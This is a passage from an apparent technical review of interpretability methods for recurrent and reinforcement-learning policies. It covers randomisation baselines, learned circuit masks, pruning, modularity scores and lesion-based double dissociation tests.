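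Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the state of the game. One was the popular idea that an agent playing Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, learns to aim at tunnels through the wall. If so, a tunnel should remain important when it moves sideways, but its importance changed with its position. In Amidar, a maze game, maps suggested that the agent used the on-screen score as a guide. Various changes to the displayed score harmed the agent's play to different degrees but left the maps much the same. The researchers also found no support for the third hypothesis, that enemies matter more to the agent when they are closer. All three hypotheses failed, but the researchers chose behaviours that looked unusual, interesting or popular, so this is not an estimate of how many published claims would fail.

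Comparisons with random networks have given more mixed results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper tests probes on language models by comparing each trained model with 100 copies that had random weights.

| Information that the probe recovers | Better than guessing | Better than the random copies |
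|---|---|---|
| sentiment of a film review | every layer | no layer |
| part of speech | every layer | middle layers only |
| location of a named place | every layer | clearly so in the final layers |

The usual comparison with guessing would have supported all three claims. Under the stricter comparison, the first claim failed, the second held only in a narrower form, and the third held for the final layers. But probes measure what information is present, and attribution scores could perform better or worse.

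Some attribution methods pass randomisation tests. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) randomised the final part of an image classifier and compared its explanations before and after. The rank correlation between them fell from one to zero on two photograph datasets, as it should if explanations depend on what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues randomised their Atari agents layer by layer, starting with the output, and the maps from most of the five methods changed clearly. The main exception added up changes across all the actions, and its maps depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this.

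### What a study should report

A study that claims sparsity should compare the trained policy with randomised networks of the same design, feeding them the same recorded observations. With $B$ random networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value that, applied to the effective number, becomes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks at least as sparse as the trained one}\}}{B + 1}$$

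Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. Claims about individual units need more care, because about six of 128 irrelevant units would pass that threshold by chance. One solution is to compare each unit's score with the highest score in each random network.

This test shows whether training made the scores sparser, not whether the units affect the actions. Wang and colleagues trained agents with fixed random recurrent weights, and those agents performed well, so units in a randomised recurrent layer can still matter once the other layers have learned to use them. The study should therefore state which layers it randomised.

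Researchers should report the effective number for at least three baselines: zero, the mean, and values from other episodes. If it is 8 with one baseline and 60 with another, the range is more informative than any single figure.

Selecting units and measuring their importance on the same episodes exaggerates that importance. If all the scores were Gaussian noise, the top ten of 128 units would look about 2.7 times as important as the average unit on the episodes used to choose them, but about average on new ones. Selection and measurement should use different episodes, not different steps from the same episode, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as independent evidence.

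Any claim about a type of policy requires several training seeds, because ten thousand episodes from one network, though enough to describe it very precisely, provide little evidence about another. Unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in another, so a study should compare effective numbers and ablation curves across seeds instead of lists of units.

The last check is to ablate equal numbers of top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random units. Most studies remove only the top-ranked units, which can show that some of them matter but not that the ranking found every unit that matters. In the brain-scan experiment, removing the top tenth of features on the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the top tenth on the modified network's map lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM's own map had missed features that mattered more. A similar comparison, with random ablations,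 revealed the failed ranking in the walking robot.

Experimenters should remove the bottom-ranked units together as well as one at a time, since the units may be able to compensate for each other. If removing them does as much harm as removing random units, the low scores are wrong, and saturated gates and latches are good causes to check first. If experimenters can remove the bottom 100 of 128 units at once and the agent's return on new episodes barely changes under more than one replacement value, the evidence for sparsity no longer depends on the scores.

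## How small a part of the network is enough

Removing the bottom 100 of 128 units also tests whether the other 28 are sufficient to run the policy, which they are if the agent's return holds up. Most ablation studies instead test whether a group of units is necessary, meaning that the agent fails without it. The two tests can pick out different units in the same network, so finding a small sufficient group does not show that its units are necessary.

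### Necessary and sufficient units

Let $v(S)$ be the agent's performance when only the units in $S$ are intact, and let $\tau$ be the lowest performance that counts as success. The set $S$ is sufficient if $v(S) \ge \tau$. It is necessary if removing only $S$ makes performance fall below $\tau$. So a set is sufficient exactly when the set of all other units is not necessary.

If two units in the T-maze agent are interchangeable, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the agent needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own. The walking robot's seven cell units are necessary as a group but may be far from sufficient.

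The smallest sufficient set can also be smaller than the set of units the policy uses. In the earlier calculation, 128 units contributed equally to a decision, and the agent was still right 88% of the time after half of them were silenced. If 88% counts as success, any 64 of those units are enough. There are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ such sets, and a search will return one that readers could mistake for the mechanism.

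### Learning a mask

Nobody can test every subset of 128 units, so researchers search by gradient descent. They freeze the network's weights and multiply each unit's activation by $m_j = \sigma(s_j)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on an adjustable score $s_j$. They then adjust the scores to minimise

$$L(s) = D(\pi, \pi_m) + \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

where $D$ measures how far the masked policy's action probabilities are from the intact policy's, and $\lambda$ is a price for each unit kept. At the end they round every $m_j$ to 0 or 1. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) uses a loss with these two parts to extract subnetworks, or circuits, from language models. In a recurrent policy the mask applies at every step, so it lesions the units it switches off. A mask over weights works in the same way, with one score per connection.

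The number of units the best mask keeps depends on the penalty $\lambda$. For the three-unit policy whose units contribute 1.8, −0.05 and −0.2 to the logit difference, the best mask keeps all three units at $\lambda = 0.0001$, units 1 and 3 at $\lambda = 0.001$, and only unit 1 at $\lambda = 0.01$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

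The choice of target matters even more. Suppose the first action is correct, and the search rewards correct actions instead of agreement with the intact policy. Units 2 and 3 both make the first action less likely, so the search drops them even with no penalty for keeping units. The probability of the correct action rises from 0.82 to 0.86. The masked policy is now better than the intact policy it was supposed to explain, because the search has used information about the task to change the policy.

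A mask search also needs a control for chance. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) learned masks over 74,160 nodes of a vision transformer, a feedforward image network, and compared each with shuffled masks that kept the same number of nodes at each location. Two identical runs of the search gave different results for 3% of the nodes, or roughly 2,200, which could be a large share of a small circuit.

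Pruning by weight size needs no search because it simply removes the weights closest to zero, usually in stages during training so that the remaining weights can adapt. A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large activation or sits in a loop that repeats its effect at every step. Because the network keeps learning as it is pruned, a successful run shows what a sparse network can learn to do, which may differ from what the dense network was doing.

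### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and then practises inside that model. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out its equations. A recurrent network updates the hidden state from the previous step, and an encoder combines the result with the new observation $x_t$ to draw a compact code $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

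The world model uses $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the observation, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The actor chooses actions using the same two vectors and learns from imagined episodes. Since the hidden state has to support all those predictions, it probably holds a lot of information that the actor never uses, so it would not be very surprising if a small circuit were enough to choose actions.

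Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, used a learned mask to look for the circuits that store memory and act on it. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance. That is the smallest case, and the abstract doesn't report the average, the tasks, the number of agents, or how random masks of the same size performed. The result is good evidence that such small circuits can be enough in this kind of agent, but it tells us little about how common they are.

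The figure is also a share of parameters, not of units. A GRU with 512 units has three recurrent weight matrices with $512^2$ entries each, or 786,432 recurrent weights. A mask that kept 0.16% of them would leave 1,258. That is enough to fully connect 20 units, which takes 1,200 weights, or to give each of the 512 units two connections. The same percentage is therefore consistent with a policy that uses about 4% of its units or all of them.

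Sobotka also found that the circuits appear early in training and that applying them as masks improves undertrained versions of the agent. One reading is that the right connections form early and the rest of training mostly suppresses interference from the others. But the mask search must itself add some learning, because an undertrained agent's own behaviour doesn't show which weights to drop to play better. That information has to come from the reward, correct actions or a better-trained agent.

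A mask could hold enough information to encode the skill itself. In a network with 10 million parameters, specifying which 0.16% to keep takes up to about 170,000 bits. Running the same search on an agent with random weights would be a useful control. If the masked random agent also played well, the skill would lie largely in the mask, and the circuit would be poor evidence about what the original agent had learned.

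The last of Sobotka's results concerns editing. A gradient-based method that uses the circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* gives an example of how such an edit can work. It holds the mask $m$ fixed and trains only the weights inside the circuit towards a new answer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla_\theta L$$

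where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ measures the distance from the new answer. A successful edit shows that these weights can change the behaviour. It doesn't show that they are special, because further training can often change a network's output through many different subsets of its weights. Editing an equal number of randomly chosen weights would test that, along with a check on how much of the agent's other behaviour each edit disturbs.

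### When a sufficient circuit is the wrong one

The most direct tests of learned masks come from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero, then pruned them to small circuits for narrow tasks. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the work and examines whether the circuits match what the full models do. These models are not recurrent policies, but the search method is similar enough that the failures are relevant here.

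In one task, the model reads a short phrase about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough to do this. The experimenter then invented a nonsense version where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model followed this rule more than 95% of the time. The search had created this behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove, rather than uncovering it in the model.

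Another task was to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names, where the pronoun should match the gender of the first. The sentences used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 found circuits with low error on the mixed-gender sentences, but many of those circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender ones.

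Similar shortcuts exist in recurrent policies. If every T-maze corridor in the search has 20 steps, a mask might preserve a memory that lasts 20 steps but not 25, although the intact agent can manage both. Researchers should therefore test masked policies in situations left out of the search.

The circuits' size changed by roughly a factor of ten depending on the value used to replace the activations of removed nodes. The circuit for the pronoun task needed about 10 nodes when that value was zero and about 100 when it was each node's mean activation. The post suggests that the larger circuits may have been more faithful to the model. The number of hidden units found to be sufficient in a recurrent policy could depend just as much on this choice.

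Tests of necessity and sufficiency also identified different nodes. When the experimenter ranked nodes by the damage from removing each one, most of the top 20 were not in the circuits. The experimenter suspects that these missing nodes only keep activations in their normal range, much like a constant bias. Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model.

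A commenter on the post points out that such results can arise when a search may remove thousands of nodes at once, because it can remove nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposes removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do as much harm as possible, instead of always removing all of them. Researchers could run the same test on a recurrent policy. If 28 units really run it, the agent should still play well whichever of the other 100 are removed, not only when all of them are.

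### Pruning a foraging agent

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) pruned recurrent agents during training. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid, and its layout changes every episode. The agent sees only a 9 × 11 window around itself, so it has to remember where it found food and water. Agents with a GRU did much better than agents without memory, which often got stuck walking in small loops.

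The standard agent had a GRU with 512 units and trained for 3 billion steps. Once it was reasonably competent, the researchers began pruning its weights by size, aiming to remove 90% of them. Other types of pruning severely harmed performance in their tests. They trained five agents from different random starting points and tried smaller networks. The table shows how many recurrent weights each GRU would have left if pruning reached its target.

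| Hidden units | Pruning target | Recurrent weights left | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | none | 786,432 | baseline |
| 512 | 90% | 78,643 | about the same |
| 128 | 90% | 4,915 | worse |
| 64 | none | 12,288 | worse |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer that an agent needs a large network to tolerate pruning. This fits the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains, by chance, a small subnetwork that could learn the task by itself. A smaller network is less likely to contain such a subnetwork.

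The comparison doesn't show that the agent needs hundreds of hidden units, because the two networks that did worse also had the fewest recurrent weights. Their other layers may have been smaller too, since the whole 64-unit network had about 550,000 parameters and the standard one had about 6.5 million. A dense GRU with 162 units would have almost exactly as many recurrent weights as the pruned 512-unit one. If it performed as well as the pruned network with the other layers held the same, the number of weights would explain the results better than the number of units.

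With a tenth of the pruned agent's recurrent weights left, the average unit still receives about 51 connections in each of the three matrices, so the agent's success does not mean that few of its units matter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention, when describing the decoding method, that some units stay inactive for entire episodes. This is better evidence of idle units than the pruning is, though a unit that is inactive in one episode may be needed in another.

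### Why decoding does not show use

To test what the hidden units represent, the researchers also used a linear formula to predict the agent's position from its 512 hidden units. They fitted the formula on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. It predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future better than chance, and it was moderately more accurate for pruned agents than for dense ones.

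The hidden state encoded the agent's position partly because these agents had a third output, alongside the policy and value heads, that was trained to predict position from the same hidden units. In agents without that output, position decoding fell to chance. Training would have rewarded encoding position even if the policy head had not used it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the policy uses the encoded position. Agents trained without the position output did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, as one would expect if position helps an agent find its way back over long distances. But the extra output changes how the whole hidden state develops, so it could have helped in some other way. A stronger test would be to replace the encoded position with that of another place and see whether the agent walks in the wrong direction.

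Being able to decode an agent's future position from its hidden state also does not show that the state contains a plan. An agent walking steadily north will probably be further north in 50 steps, so a decoder could predict its future position fairly well from a hidden state that records only its current position and direction.

In pruned agents, the units with large weights in the formula for past positions overlapped less with those in the formula for future positions, especially 50 steps away. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a sign of modular encoding. Their type of regression spreads weight over units that carry the same signal, so two identical units get half each. If pruning removes such duplicates, the formulas will have fewer large weights and overlap less, even if the network has no separate systems for past and future. To show that the network has separate systems,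 researchers would need to ablate each group of units.

### Separate excitatory and inhibitory units

Some networks become sparse without any pruning. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* makes each unit either excitatory or inhibitory by writing the recurrent weights as

$$W = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_0)\,D$$

where $D$ holds one sign per unit and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry of $W_0$ with zero. The network learns both the signs and the weights. The paper defines sparsity as the share of weights smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of all the weights' absolute sizes. By this measure, the constrained actors and critics were sparse in both a simulated lunar lander and a simulated running robot, while ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs were close to zero.

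Much of this gap exists before the agent learns anything. The entries of $W_0$ start as random draws centred on zero, so ReLU sets about half of them to zero. The measure is therefore about 52% for an untrained constrained network, compared with about 5% for an ordinary matrix of Gaussian weights. ReLU also has zero slope below zero, so gradient descent can do little to restore a connection that has been set to zero.

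Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which still keeps excitatory and inhibitory units separate, removed the sparsity advantage on a set of 20 supervised cognitive tasks. The sparsity therefore comes from ReLU, not from that separation. Average accuracy on those tasks also fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and performance on the lunar lander task got worse. The lost sparsity may be the reason, but the recurrent weights also grew without limit during training, which could hurt performance by itself.

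To check that the tiny weights are irrelevant, the experimenters set them to zero, and accuracy on the cognitive tasks barely changed. This is an easy test for a constrained network to pass, because so many of those weights are already zero. The check covers only the cognitive tasks, not the actors and critics.

In these experiments, the actor and the critic, which estimates future reward, were separate recurrent networks, so the experimenters could constrain either alone. The table shows the average return for the best of nine learning-rate combinations, with five training runs for each.

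| Actor | Critic | Lunar lander | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 20 | 1,687 |
| constrained | ordinary | 10 | 2,020 |
| ordinary | constrained | 103 | 4,332 |
| constrained | constrained | 134 | 3,871 |

Most of the improvement came from constraining the critic, whose units cannot affect actions after training. The robot that ran best chose its actions with an ordinary LSTM, whose weight sparsity was close to zero. These results suggest that the constraint helps training, but they give little reason to think that an actor with sparse weights controls the agent better.

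In an ordinary lunar lander actor with 64 hidden units and hardly any tiny weights, the units repeated the same pattern about every four steps and carried little information about the phase of the landing. The constrained actor had far fewer effective connections but more varied activity. Dense weights therefore don't show that many units have different functions.

### From weights to units

Sparse weights set an upper bound on the number of relevant units. A hidden unit can affect an action only if a chain of remaining weights leads from it to the policy head, so a researcher can count the units with such a chain and rule out the rest. The count requires no assumptions about activity or replacement values, provided the removed weights are exactly zero.

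The ceiling on how many units can affect the policy can be surprisingly high. If the 1,258 weights left in the masked GRU were scattered at random over its 512 units, and the policy head took input from only a dozen of those units, about 450 units would still have a path to the policy head. Removing 99.8% of the recurrent weights would then have ruled out only about one unit in eight. The ceiling is much lower if the surviving weights are concentrated on a few units.

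A unit below the ceiling may still be irrelevant, because the signal along its route may be too weak to change any decision. To find out how few units are enough, researchers can train a mask with one score per hidden unit, instead of one per weight, so that the masked policy matches the intact policy's action probabilities. If the kept units still reproduce the agent's choices in new episodes, even when random subsets of the other units are restored, they form a sufficient set for that agent and those situations. Repeating the search from different starting points would show whether the agent has one such set or many.

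## Testing whether groups of units form modules

If 28 of a policy's 128 hidden units are enough to run it, those 28 may work as one mechanism or as several. To find out, an experimenter divides the units into groups and checks whether each group has a function it can still perform when the others are removed. Units can be grouped by their connections, their activity or their effects on the output, and these methods often produce different groups.

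A structural module is a group of units with many or strong connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group that serves one function and whose removal does little damage to other functions. Ordinary training does not ensure that a group that meets one definition also meets the other.

### Scoring the wiring

Community detection, the part of network science that looks for groups in social and biological networks, measures structural modularity with a score called $Q$. *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes it as the fraction of links that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected if the links were placed at random. For a network with total link weight $w$,

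$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{w_c}{w} - \left(\frac{k_c}{2w}\right)^2\right]$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of the links inside group $c$ and $k_c$ is the total weight of all link ends attached to its units. In a neural network, the link weights are usually the absolute values of the connection weights.

If six units form two triangles joined by one link, six of the seven links are inside a triangle, a fraction of 0.86. Each triangle has 7 of the 14 link ends, so the expected fraction is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and $Q$ is 0.36. Putting all six units in one group gives a $Q$ of zero. The highest possible score for $K$ equal and fully separate groups is $1 - 1/K$, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* notes, so the maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten.

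An analyst who doesn't know the groups in advance runs a search that tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest $Q$. This search finds groups even in random wiring. According to *Comparing community structure identification*, a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links has a maximum $Q$ of 0.208. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) warns against relying on the raw value of $Q$, though researchers often treat a value above 0.25 or 0.3 as a sign of modules. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) advises comparing a network's highest $Q$ with that of random networks of the same size. It also advises against comparing $Q$ between networks of very different sizes, because the maximum usually grows with size.

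A modularity score far above chance may have nothing to do with function. *Communities and bottlenecks* shows that treelike networks score highly, and a chain is the simplest tree. Dividing the earlier chain of 100 units into ten equal segments gives a $Q$ of 0.81, although no segment can work without the others.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) measured how closely wiring and function correspond in small recurrent networks trained with supervised learning. Each network had two modules of 25 units, and each module saw an image of a different digit. A module had to recognise its own digit, but the correct answer also depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed. Ideally, the modules would share only one bit of information.

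Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring by allowing a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules, which gives

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

With a tenth of the possible connections between the two modules present, about 62 of 625 in each direction, $Q$ is 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.5. Yet the modules were only weakly specialised at this level, whether the researchers measured specialisation by decoding the digits, by ablation or by correlating the modules' activity. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. It was also stronger when the modules had few units, and when each had its own input instead of both receiving both digits.

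Functional groups can also exist when the recurrent weights have a low $Q$. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks to separate mixed signals while discouraging two groups of units from carrying the same information. The networks' recurrent weights had a $Q$ of only about 0.09. But community detection on the correlations between units' activity recovered the two groups almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.93, compared with 0.02 for networks trained without that pressure. The $Q$ of the weights alone therefore can't establish whether a network has functional groups.

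### Grouping units by activity or by effect

An analyst can apply the same search to any table of similarities between units. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, divide the possible measures of similarity into two families. "Upstream" measures compare how units respond to inputs, for example by the size of the covariance between their activities. "Downstream" measures compare how units affect the output. One of these is

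$$S_{ij} = \left|\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_a \frac{\partial y_a}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

where $y_a$ is the network's score for answer $a$, $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and the average is over $K$ inputs. Two units are similar by this measure if small changes to them push the answers in the same direction, or consistently in opposite directions.

Suppose a foraging agent has four units. Units 1 and 2 become active when it sees food, and units 3 and 4 when it sees water. Units 1 and 3 raise the logit for turning left, while units 2 and 4 raise the logit for moving forward. Grouping the units by covariance pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while grouping them by downstream effect pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Lesions would support both groupings, since removing units 1 and 2 stops the agent from responding to food, and removing units 1 and 3 stops it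 from turning left. Which pairs count as modules depends on whether "function" means responding to a kind of object or producing a kind of movement.

Lange and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they compared four upstream and four downstream measures on 249 trained feedforward classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Measures from the same family usually agreed about which units belonged together, but the two families agreed little with each other. Agreement between the families was only slightly lower in 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures existed before training, so it may reflect the architecture more than learning.

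These networks have no memory, whereas a recurrent policy does. In a recurrent policy, a downstream measure computed only from the current action would miss units that only store information, and single-step attribution misses them too. Groups found by decoding, such as the units for past and future positions in pruned foraging agents, are upstream groups and may not match the groups that control behaviour.

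The same study also shows how a high $Q$ can come from duplication. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, raised $Q$ more than either of the two weight penalties tried, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over more units. The number of groups barely changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another. A search that finds such copies identifies units that can replace each other, but does not establish whether the groups do different jobs.

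### Vector and transition units in navigation agents

The standard test for separate functions is double dissociation, which neuroscientists developed to interpret brain injuries. Removing group A must harm function 1 more than function 2, and removing group B must do the reverse. A single lesion can't show that the functions are separate, because function 1 may be more sensitive to any damage.

The most direct test on recurrent policies is in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025). They trained 20 agents, each from a different random starting point, to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Every square had its own identity, and the layout changed on every trial. The agent received noisy estimates of the positions of the goal and nearby landmarks, roughly what a glance at a map beforehand would provide.

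At each step, the agent moved by choosing either a direction, such as up or left, or the identity of a neighbouring square. Both kinds of action led to the same squares, so the agent's choice indicated its strategy. Lan and colleagues call choosing directions a vector-based strategy and choosing identities a transition-based one. Some trials allowed both kinds of action, and others allowed only directions or only identities.

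Each agent had an LSTM with 100 hidden units, followed by separate policy and value heads, and trained for about 8.4 billion steps. When free to choose, the agents used directions on 73.2% of steps, close to the 73.8% for people doing a similar task. Like people, they tended to switch to identities when next to a landmark or the goal.

To find the units behind each strategy, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each of the eight action logits each unit's cell state explained. They averaged the results separately over the four direction logits and the four identity logits. They called the ten units that best explained the direction logits "vector" units, and the ten that best explained the identity logits "transition" units. As a control, they used the ten units that explained both kinds of logit least well, which they called "unspecialized".

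The paper is inconsistent about the number of units in each group. The results and the descriptions of unit selection give 10, but a figure caption and the description of the decoding analysis give 20. One statistical test includes 600 units in total, which fits three groups of 10 in each of 20 agents.

The researchers then lesioned one group at a time by setting its cell and hidden states to zero, and counted how many extra steps the agent needed to reach the goal. The table gives the average difference between two lesions, in standard deviations across agents, calculated from the reported $t$ statistics.

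| Actions allowed | More harmful lesion | Less harmful lesion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| directions only | vector | transition | 1.1 |
| directions only | vector | unspecialized | 2.3 |
| identities only | transition | vector | 2.1 |
| identities only | transition | unspecialized | 1.6 |

This is a double dissociation, and it holds across 20 independently trained agents. Comparing lesions within each condition was sensible because even the intact agents needed many more steps when they could use only identities, so extra steps in one condition are not equivalent to extra steps in the other.

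When both kinds of action were available, lesioning the vector units made the agents use directions less, and lesioning the transition units made them use identities less. The first effect could occur if the vector units raised all four direction logits equally, which would make directions more likely to be chosen without helping the agent choose between them. But in the directions-only trials, an equal rise could not have affected any choice because the identity actions were unavailable. The harm from lesioning the vector units in those trials is therefore better evidence that they help select the right direction.

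The groups also carried different information. Linear decoders recovered the positions of the agent and the goal more accurately from the vector units. Whether the agent was next to a landmark or the goal was decoded more accurately from the transition units. Vector units were more likely to respond to the same part of the grid regardless of the landmarks, while transition units more often responded to landmarks or to a combination of landmark and place.

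### Specialised units without separate modules

Lan and colleagues conclude that the agents developed separate modules. The lesions support a weaker claim, that some units matter more to one strategy and some to the other. Choosing the most extreme units to lesion can produce a double dissociation even in a network with no natural division into modules.

Suppose three hypothetical networks each have 100 units, and the harm from a lesion equals the share of the total contribution it removes. In the first, 50 units serve directions and 50 serve identities. In the second, units range evenly from pure direction units to pure identity units. In the third, each unit's contributions to the two functions are unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1. An experimenter lesions the ten units in each network that contribute most to directions.

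| Network | Harm to directions | Harm to identities |
|---|---|---|
| two separate blocks | 20% | 0% |
| even gradient | 19% | 1% |
| unrelated contributions | 19% | 10% |
| any of them, ten random units | 10% | 10% |

Lesioning the ten best identity units reverses the pattern of deficits. All three networks therefore show a double dissociation, but only the first consists of two modules. The third doesn't even have units that favour one function at the expense of the other.

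Lesioning random groups of units would distinguish the third network from the first two. If the vector units form a module, lesioning them should harm the use of identities less than lesioning ten random units does. Lan and colleagues didn't lesion random groups, and their control units were the ones least likely to matter to either strategy. Their control shows that the harm depends on which ten units are lesioned, but not that the vector lesion spared the use of identities, because lesioning an average group would probably also do more damage than lesioning the control group.

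To tell a gradient from two blocks, the experimenter has to lesion units further down the ranking. If the experimenter lesions successive groups of ten, starting with the best direction units, the harm to identities in the gradient network rises by 2 percentage points per group, from 1% to 19%. With two blocks, the harm stays at zero for the first five groups and then jumps to 20%. In the actual agents, the three lesioned groups contain at most 30 of the 100 units, and the other 70 or more may or may not include units intermediate between the vector and transition units.

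In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) provide a cleaner separation, using supervised networks, including LSTMs. They trained an LSTM to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each. They then learned a mask that kept the weights needed for one sum, and inverted it to remove those weights and keep the rest.

| Weights kept | Correct on $a+b$ | Correct on $c+d$ |
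|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 100% |
| those found for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| all except those | 2% | 100% |

Chance accuracy is 1%. Each part of the network can therefore do its own sum without the other part, and searching for the weights behind the second sum gave nearly the same result in reverse. This is stronger evidence of modularity than finding that one lesion does more harm than another. But the task made separation easy because the two sums had separate inputs and outputs. In another task, the LSTM used the same inputs and outputs to add or multiply. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights for one operation, the network tended to give invalid answers to the other, which they take as a sign that the two operations were more intertwined.

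Two functions can share a unit but use different weights. For example, an LSTM gate may respond to the input through one set of weights and to the previous hidden state through another. Lesioning the unit would damage both functions, so a test on units could miss a separation that exists in the weights.

### Policies trained to be modular

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) changed the training so that modules would form. Its policies were feedforward, with two hidden layers of 32 units and no memory between steps. The results show that modules can form in a reinforcement-learning policy, but they are not evidence about recurrent policies.

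The researchers gave every unit a position on a plane and added a penalty for each connection that grew with both its weight and its length:

$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big(1 + (d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}|\big)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two units and ranges from 1 to about 1.41 for neighbouring layers. For small weights, the penalty on the longest connection is about nine times that on the shortest. The logarithm makes the penalty on two medium weights larger than on one large weight, so it favours a few strong connections. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of units within a layer when this lowered the penalty, so useful connections could become shorter instead of disappearing. Afterwards the researchers deleted the smallest weights and trained the policy further without the penalty.

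The usual search for a high $Q$ worked poorly on these networks. The score's random baseline assumes that any two units could be connected, but a feedforward network connects only neighbouring layers, so the search tended to split modules that ran from input to output. A recurrent layer fits the assumption better because any hidden unit can connect to any other. But in an LSTM, each unit has four recurrent weights from every other unit, one for each gate and one for the new content, and an analyst has to decide how to combine them.

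Soligo and colleagues took the groups found by the usual search and merged neighbouring ones to raise the sum of two scores, isolation and correlation alignment. Isolation is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it, averaged over modules. Correlation alignment measures how well the groups match those found from correlations between the units' activity, where 0 is a match no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.15, isolation rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and alignment from 0.24 to 0.83. The merging itself raises both scores, so their increase with $\lambda$ is more informative than their values.

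The agents moved around small grids to either reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or reach the correct one of two keys. The policies split into a module for each axis of movement. To test the modules, the researchers disabled one at a time by setting all its parameters to −50. The table shows the results for two policies on the key task, one trained with a strong penalty ($\lambda = 0.12$) and one with a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.02$).

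| Penalty | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | none | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| strong | vertical | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| strong | horizontal | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| weak | none | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| weak | vertical | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| weak | horizontal | 72% | 28% | 16% |

The strongly penalised policy shows a clear double dissociation in how often each kind of move occurs, and the weakly penalised one shows a less even dissociation. The test itself may produce some of this pattern. If a module includes the output units for moving up and down, setting their incoming parameters to −50 would tend to suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module computes. The shares of up/down and left/right moves also have to add up to 100%, so a rise in left/right moves doesn't mean that the agent still navigates well horizontally. A fairer check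 would place the key directly to the agent's left or right, so that the agent needs only the horizontal module to reach it.

A further test is to reverse the sign of every parameter in a module, which should make the module's moves wrong instead of rare. In the strongly penalised policy, reversing the vertical module made 99% of the moves vertical and almost all of them useless, and reversing the horizontal module did the same for horizontal moves. In the weakly penalised policy, reversing either module made about 80% of the moves vertical, so the two were not fully separate. Neither test included random groups of parameters for comparison.

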